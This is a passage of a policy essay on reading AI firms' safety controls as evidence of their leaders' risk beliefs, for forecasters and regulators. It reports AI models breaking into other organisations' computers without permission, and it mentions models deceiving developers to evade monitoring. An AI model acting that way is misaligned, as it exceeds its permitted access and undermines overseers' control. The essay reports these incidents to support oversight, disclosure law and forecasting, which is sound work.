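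Two comments come closer to describing what people say in private. A Google engineer wrote that most industry leaders see "an uncomfortably high probability" of things going terribly wrong. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". If that is accurate, many insiders are far more worried than their companies' official documents suggest. But each comment is one person's impression of what others think, and the people who sign such a statement are probably more worried than their colleagues.

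OpenAI as a company cautiously endorsed the effort. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that AI might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to slow it down. Within weeks the company had halted much of its own training, which suggests that its leaders were more worried about the present than the endorsement implied.

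The signature counts and the companies' controls seem to conflict on whether Anthropic or OpenAI was more worried. The saved list has 533 signatories from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, but in August OpenAI stopped training while Anthropic said it didn't need to. This may be because hundreds of researchers can sign a letter, but only a few executives can stop a training run. The counts also need adjusting for company size, since Google had only 191 signatories despite employing far more people than Anthropic.

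Sam Altman's remarks match a control more closely than the letter does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman described the Hugging Face break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. His remarks and the halt involve the same person, incident and period, which makes it more plausible that fear was one of the motives. But Altman was explaining the company's decision to the public, and he gave no estimate of the risk.

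#### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Testimony under oath ought to be better evidence, since a witness who lies risks prosecution. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for turning a nonprofit into a for-profit business, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. When asked, he agreed that his own company, xAI, had the same problem.

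The admission reflected badly on xAI, which makes it more believable, but it is too vague to compare with xAI's controls. Musk also needed to argue that profit makes AI more dangerous, and he could hardly have exempted his own company without looking absurd.

The judge limited discussion of AI's dangers, the subject that matters here. SecurityWeek reports that she warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by them. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) says that she barred an expert witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, from discussing extinction or catastrophe. According to Fortune (2026), the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

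A lawsuit over damage from an AI break-in would be more likely to reveal private risk estimates, because the victims' lawyers would want to show that the company's leaders had foreseen the danger. An outsider could then compare those estimates with the company's controls at the time. But the documents would come from a company that had had a serious accident, so they would not show whether the method works for companies that haven't.

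## Using the readings in forecasts and oversight

Forecasters and regulators have to act long before a lawsuit exposes a firm's files. A forecaster may want to know whether a laboratory's new precaution makes a break-in by one of its models more or less likely next year, and a regulator may want to know which laboratory to question first. Both can start from a reading, which is an outsider's estimate of what a firm's leaders believe, inferred from one of the firm's controls. But the leaders' beliefs don't directly answer either question.

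### A forecast that can turn out wrong

A forecaster needs a question whose answer everyone will agree on afterwards. "Will Anthropic stay cautious in 2027?" fails because people will disagree about what counts as cautious. "Will Anthropic start pretraining its next model in January?" is better, but outsiders may never learn the start date. "Will Anthropic announce by 15 February 2027 that it has extended its delay beyond January?" works because outsiders would see whether Anthropic made the announcement.

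Undisclosed events are a particular problem. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's models broke into another company, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Anyone who had scored those firms as free of incidents in June would have been wrong. Forecasters are safer asking what a firm will have confirmed by a certain date, and assuming that more has happened than firms have confirmed.

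Suppose a forecaster asks whether the invented laboratory will confirm by 31 December 2027 that one of its models entered another organisation's computers without permission during that year. The forecaster puts the chance at 20%, based on the public record of such break-ins.

The laboratory has not yet announced any new control, so this is the time to decide how much weight one would deserve. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the laboratory's leaders hold a high estimate of the risk, and that such leaders would be twice as likely as others to delay a training run. The forecaster puts the chance of a break-in at 34% if the leaders hold a high estimate and 14% if they don't, which gives a weighted average of the original 20%.

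The laboratory then announces a six-week delay to improve its security. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the chance that its leaders hold a high estimate rises from 30% to 46%, and the chance of a confirmed break-in becomes

46% × 34% + 54% × 14% ≈ 23%

A large change in the forecaster's view of how worried the leaders are has moved the forecast by only three points, because worried leaders are often wrong and unworried ones sometimes have accidents. The delay should also make the laboratory safer. If it removes a quarter of the risk, the forecast falls to about 17%, below its level before the announcement. The forecaster should then be slightly less worried about 2027, even though the leaders are probably more worried than the forecaster had thought.

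All of these inputs are guesses, so the forecaster should try others. If worried leaders were four times as likely to delay and the delay did not reduce the risk, the estimate would be 27%. If they were only 1.2 times as likely to delay and the delay halved the risk, it would be 10%. The forecaster should report a best guess of 17% and a range of 10% to 27%.

#### Predicting the next control

Private documents seldom become public, but new controls often do, so a forecaster can check a reading by predicting what the firm will do next. Suppose leaders with a high risk estimate have a 70% chance of extending the delay by the end of March, and other leaders have a 20% chance. The forecaster now thinks there is a 46% chance that the estimate is high, so the chance of an extension is about 43%. The forecaster should raise the 46% to 75% if the laboratory extends the delay, and lower it to 24%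 if it doesn't.

The outcome of one forecast is weak evidence of whether the readings help. The Brier score, a common way to score many forecasts, squares the gap between each forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A 43% forecast scores 0.32 if the extension happens and 0.18 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. If the readings help, a person who studies firms' controls should score better over several dozen forecasts than one who only knows how often firms extend their delays.

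Good scores would still not prove that the forecaster had understood what a firm's leaders believe, because a firm that follows a published schedule is easy to predict regardless of their beliefs.

### When the firm has read the same news

The gap between 34% and 14% assumes that the leaders know something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose instead that they delayed the run because they had read about the Hugging Face break-in. The forecaster had already counted that incident when estimating a 20% chance of a break-in, so the leaders' worry adds no information. The delay should change the forecast only because it improves security, which lowers the estimate to 15%. Raising the estimate because the leaders seem afraid would count the Hugging Face incident twice. If five other laboratories tightened their security in the same week, a forecaster who also raised the estimate for each of them could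 count it seven times.

OpenAI's first restrictions in August 2026 followed a break-in that outsiders soon knew about. But it held up work on Astra because of test results they had not seen, so that part of the halt gave them new evidence. Once OpenAI published test results on 1 September, forecasters could use those directly and should have given the halt less weight.

### Questions before accusations

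A regulator can use the same reasoning to decide which firms to inspect. Suppose 10 of 100 AI firms have a serious safety problem that they have not disclosed. In a given year, six of those 10 make a large change to their controls without explaining it, and so do 18 of the other 90. An inspector who visited all 24 would find a problem at one in four, compared with one in ten if the visits were random. That is enough to justify writing to the 24 firms but not fining them, since 18 of them have no such problem. The inspector should also visit a few of the remaining 76 firms, because four of them have problems too.

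In its letter, the regulator should ask what the control cost, what evidence prompted it, who made the decision and which alternatives they rejected, because the outsider's calculation lacks this information. Many of the answers will be routine. For example, a firm may have dropped a filter because a newer one does the same job, or stopped a training run because the chips arrived late. If the answer doesn't match the firm's records, or the firm won't give one, the regulator has a better reason to inspect.

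Overseers have reason to ask about new safeguards as well as abandoned ones, since a firm that suddenly doubles its security budget may have learned something that others need to know. But a firm may not add safeguards if it expects to get into trouble for doing so.

### Why American courts ignore repairs

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this problem in American courts. If someone takes a measure after an injury, and the measure would have made that injury less likely, nobody can use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. For example, if a visitor falls on a shop's stairs and the owner then installs a handrail, the visitor's lawyer can't offer the handrail as proof that the owner was careless.

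The official committee note, printed in *Rules of Evidence Rule 407*, gives two reasons for the rule. First, a repair is not really an admission of fault, because the injury may have been an accident or the victim's own doing. The note quotes an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. The committee thought this reason was too weak to justify the rule alone, since a repair might still be some evidence of fault. Its second and "more impressive" reason was that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them from doing so.

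A lawyer can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the owner denies it. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in federal court, it could not use the monitoring OpenAI added in August to prove that OpenAI was negligent in July. But if a monitored model damaged a hospital in December, the hospital could use the monitoring as evidence, because it was added before the damage. The rule doesn't define "remedial measure", and judges have disagreed about what counts.

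Forecasters don't have to follow Rule 407. Bramwell's point justifies giving a repair a low likelihood ratio, but not ignoring it. The second reason for the rule matters more to regulators, because firms will remember their decisions. A regulator could promise to ask what prompted a new safeguard but never to treat the safeguard itself as proof of fault.

### Jurors who punished the calculation

Rule 407 covers a handrail added after an accident, but not an earlier memo in which the owner estimated how many people would fall. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi 2015) describes two experiments on how jurors react to such memos. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 700 people eligible for jury service a story about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a better electrical system, or $4 million per life, but had not done so.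 A court had already awarded compensation to the victims' families. The participants decided whether to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and how much.

| What the company had done | Share in favour of punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis, though it thought there might be some risk | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
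| Did the same with the government's value of $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Had an analysis by a staff engineer but never used it | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method received ten times the punishment of the company that did no risk analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a figure they had to exceed. At best, a company that had analysed the risk faced the same median award as the one that hadn't, and that result required a careful explanation of why such analyses save lives.

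These people were responding to a short description, whereas a real jury hears both sides and argues about the verdict. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges were less prone to such errors than jurors. MacCoun wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that he thought the jurors' reaction unsurprising after the outcry over the Ford Pinto, whose maker had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety alteration.

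Real juries have reacted in a similar way. In 1973, a General Motors engineer valued a life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fires from leaking fuel was worth about $2.20 per new car. The memo came up at a 1999 trial, where lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu argued that a safer fuel tank would have cost $8.59. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. It may have had good reason to be angry, since economists at the time of the trial valued a life at about $7 million, which would have made the safer tank worth far more than it cost. But the experiments show that a better calculation might not have helped.

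GM later told its staff to avoid certain words in reports, including "defect", "dangerous" and "safety". In 2014, it began recalling millions of cars with faulty ignition switches, which it linked to at least 13 deaths. The 315-page investigation report that GM commissioned contains no mention of safety studies of the switch. Viscusi thinks GM probably learned from earlier verdicts to stop analysing risks, but acknowledges that nobody has proved the connection.

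### How penalties spoil the evidence

An AI firm could learn to hide its estimates in the same way, and also to avoid precautions. Suppose the invented laboratory's leaders see a 5% chance of a $20 billion break-out, and a $200 million delay would remove a quarter of that risk. The delay would cut their expected loss by $250 million, more than it costs, so they should choose it. But if announcing it would also cost them $100 million in hearings and lost contracts, they do better to carry on, and the chance of a break-out stays at 5% instead of falling to 3.75%. They might also spend $5 million on a committee and a long policy document. This would please their critics without reducing the risk.

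Punishing firms for announcing delays would leave outsiders with worse evidence. Suppose 80% of worried firms and 40% of unworried ones used to announce delays. Once announcements start to attract punishment, most of the worried firms stop making them, because they have the most to hide. If only 30% of worried firms and 35% of unworried ones still announce delays, an announcement becomes slight evidence that a firm is *not* worried. An outsider who kept using the old ratio of 2 would mistake it for evidence of worry and overestimate its strength.

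Viscusi's solution is a safe harbour, a legal protection for anyone who meets certain conditions. Plaintiffs could not use a company's risk analysis against it if the analysis followed government methods and valued lives as the government does. The company would lose this protection if it refused to pay for a safety measure that its own analysis showed was worth the money. This exception seems sensible, but it would give a company a reason to make the analysis come out against the measure. That would be easy to do for an AI catastrophe, because nobody can look up its probability.

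### Asking the firm

A government can also require a firm to disclose what it thinks the risks are. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly does this for developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| What the developer must provide | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, with reasons for any important change | Within 30 days of the change | The public |
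| A summary of its risk assessments for a new model | By the model's release | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report of any critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State officials, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

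SB 53's requirements address some of the hardest problems in reading controls. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident, so everyone knows which harm the developer is assessing. A developer must also explain changes to its framework, so outsiders don't have to guess the reasons. But the law doesn't require a probability, so a developer could call the risk "low" and the state would have to infer what that meant.

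The law defines an incident narrowly. An event counts only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. So the law did not require OpenAI to report the event that led it to stop much of its training. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training and testing, and try out safe harbours for firms that report early and candidly.

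Developers also face little pressure to tell the truth. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law produces "disclosure of intentions" but that managing catastrophic risk requires proof that developers comply.

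Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, are more favourable. They describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws: the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. They consider it a critical first step, but say that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and has to make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. (One of the writers now works at Anthropic, one of the advisers at OpenAI, and another writer at the state office that receives the reports.)

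The two assessments differ mainly over how much to expect from a first law, but both imply that the checking is the weakest part. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds the same weakness in New York's and Illinois's laws, which also require incident reports but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Illinois does require an independent audit every year.

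### Evaluators inside the company

An outside auditor could see much of what the public can't, such as the security team's rejected requests or the forecasts in a board paper. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

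Krywko spoke to two sceptical experts for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argued that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expected decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

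Chiodo's two points are in tension. An evaluator has to spend time with the leaders to learn what they believe, but the more time they spend together, the more the evaluator may come to see things their way. Rotating evaluators every few months would help, though they would know less about the company.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. Cotra therefore recommends that companies and investigators publish as much of the evidence as they can, along with their judgments about it.

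Cotra expects competitors to copy safety methods that they can read about in detail, since sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists with no stake in a company could form their own views, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently. Readers could also tell whether an evaluator did a good job, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. She admits that METR could not fully meet this standard, since its report on the break-in left out its prompts and code.

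If companies did as Cotra suggests, outsiders would have much less need to know what the leaders think. They could estimate the danger directly from the results of a hundred escape tests, instead of inferring a chief executive's opinion from a training delay. Publishing the results would not remove the legal problem that Viscusi found, because a published failure also shows that the company knew of the danger. But if the law made every developer publish results from the same tests, a company would no longer single itself out by being candid.

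### What controls add to compulsory disclosure

Controls that go beyond what the law requires can still be evidence that a firm is worried. Compulsory disclosure makes them easier to interpret because it can show when the firm adopted the controls, what they are for, and sometimes how much they cost.

The public will also still have to learn much of what it knows from firms' controls. SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymised totals. A forecaster could use it to settle a question about the whole industry, but not about a named company. A control such as halting a training run may be visible within days.

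Even perfect evidence about a model would not show what its developer will do next. Two boards can read the same test results and disagree about whether to stop. The internal controls each board has paid for in the past are a clue to what it will decide.

Regulators who receive the confidential summaries can compare them with the firm's conduct. Suppose the invented laboratory tells the state that the chance of a $20 billion break-out is below 0.1%, and in the same quarter spends $200 million on a delay to prevent one. Even if the delay removed the whole risk, it would reduce the expected loss by less than $20 million. The leaders may have had other reasons that justified the rest of the spending, they may be willing to spend far more than the expected loss to avoid a break-out, or they may not believe the figure they filed. The regulator can't tell which from the delay alone, but can ask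 the firm to explain the difference.
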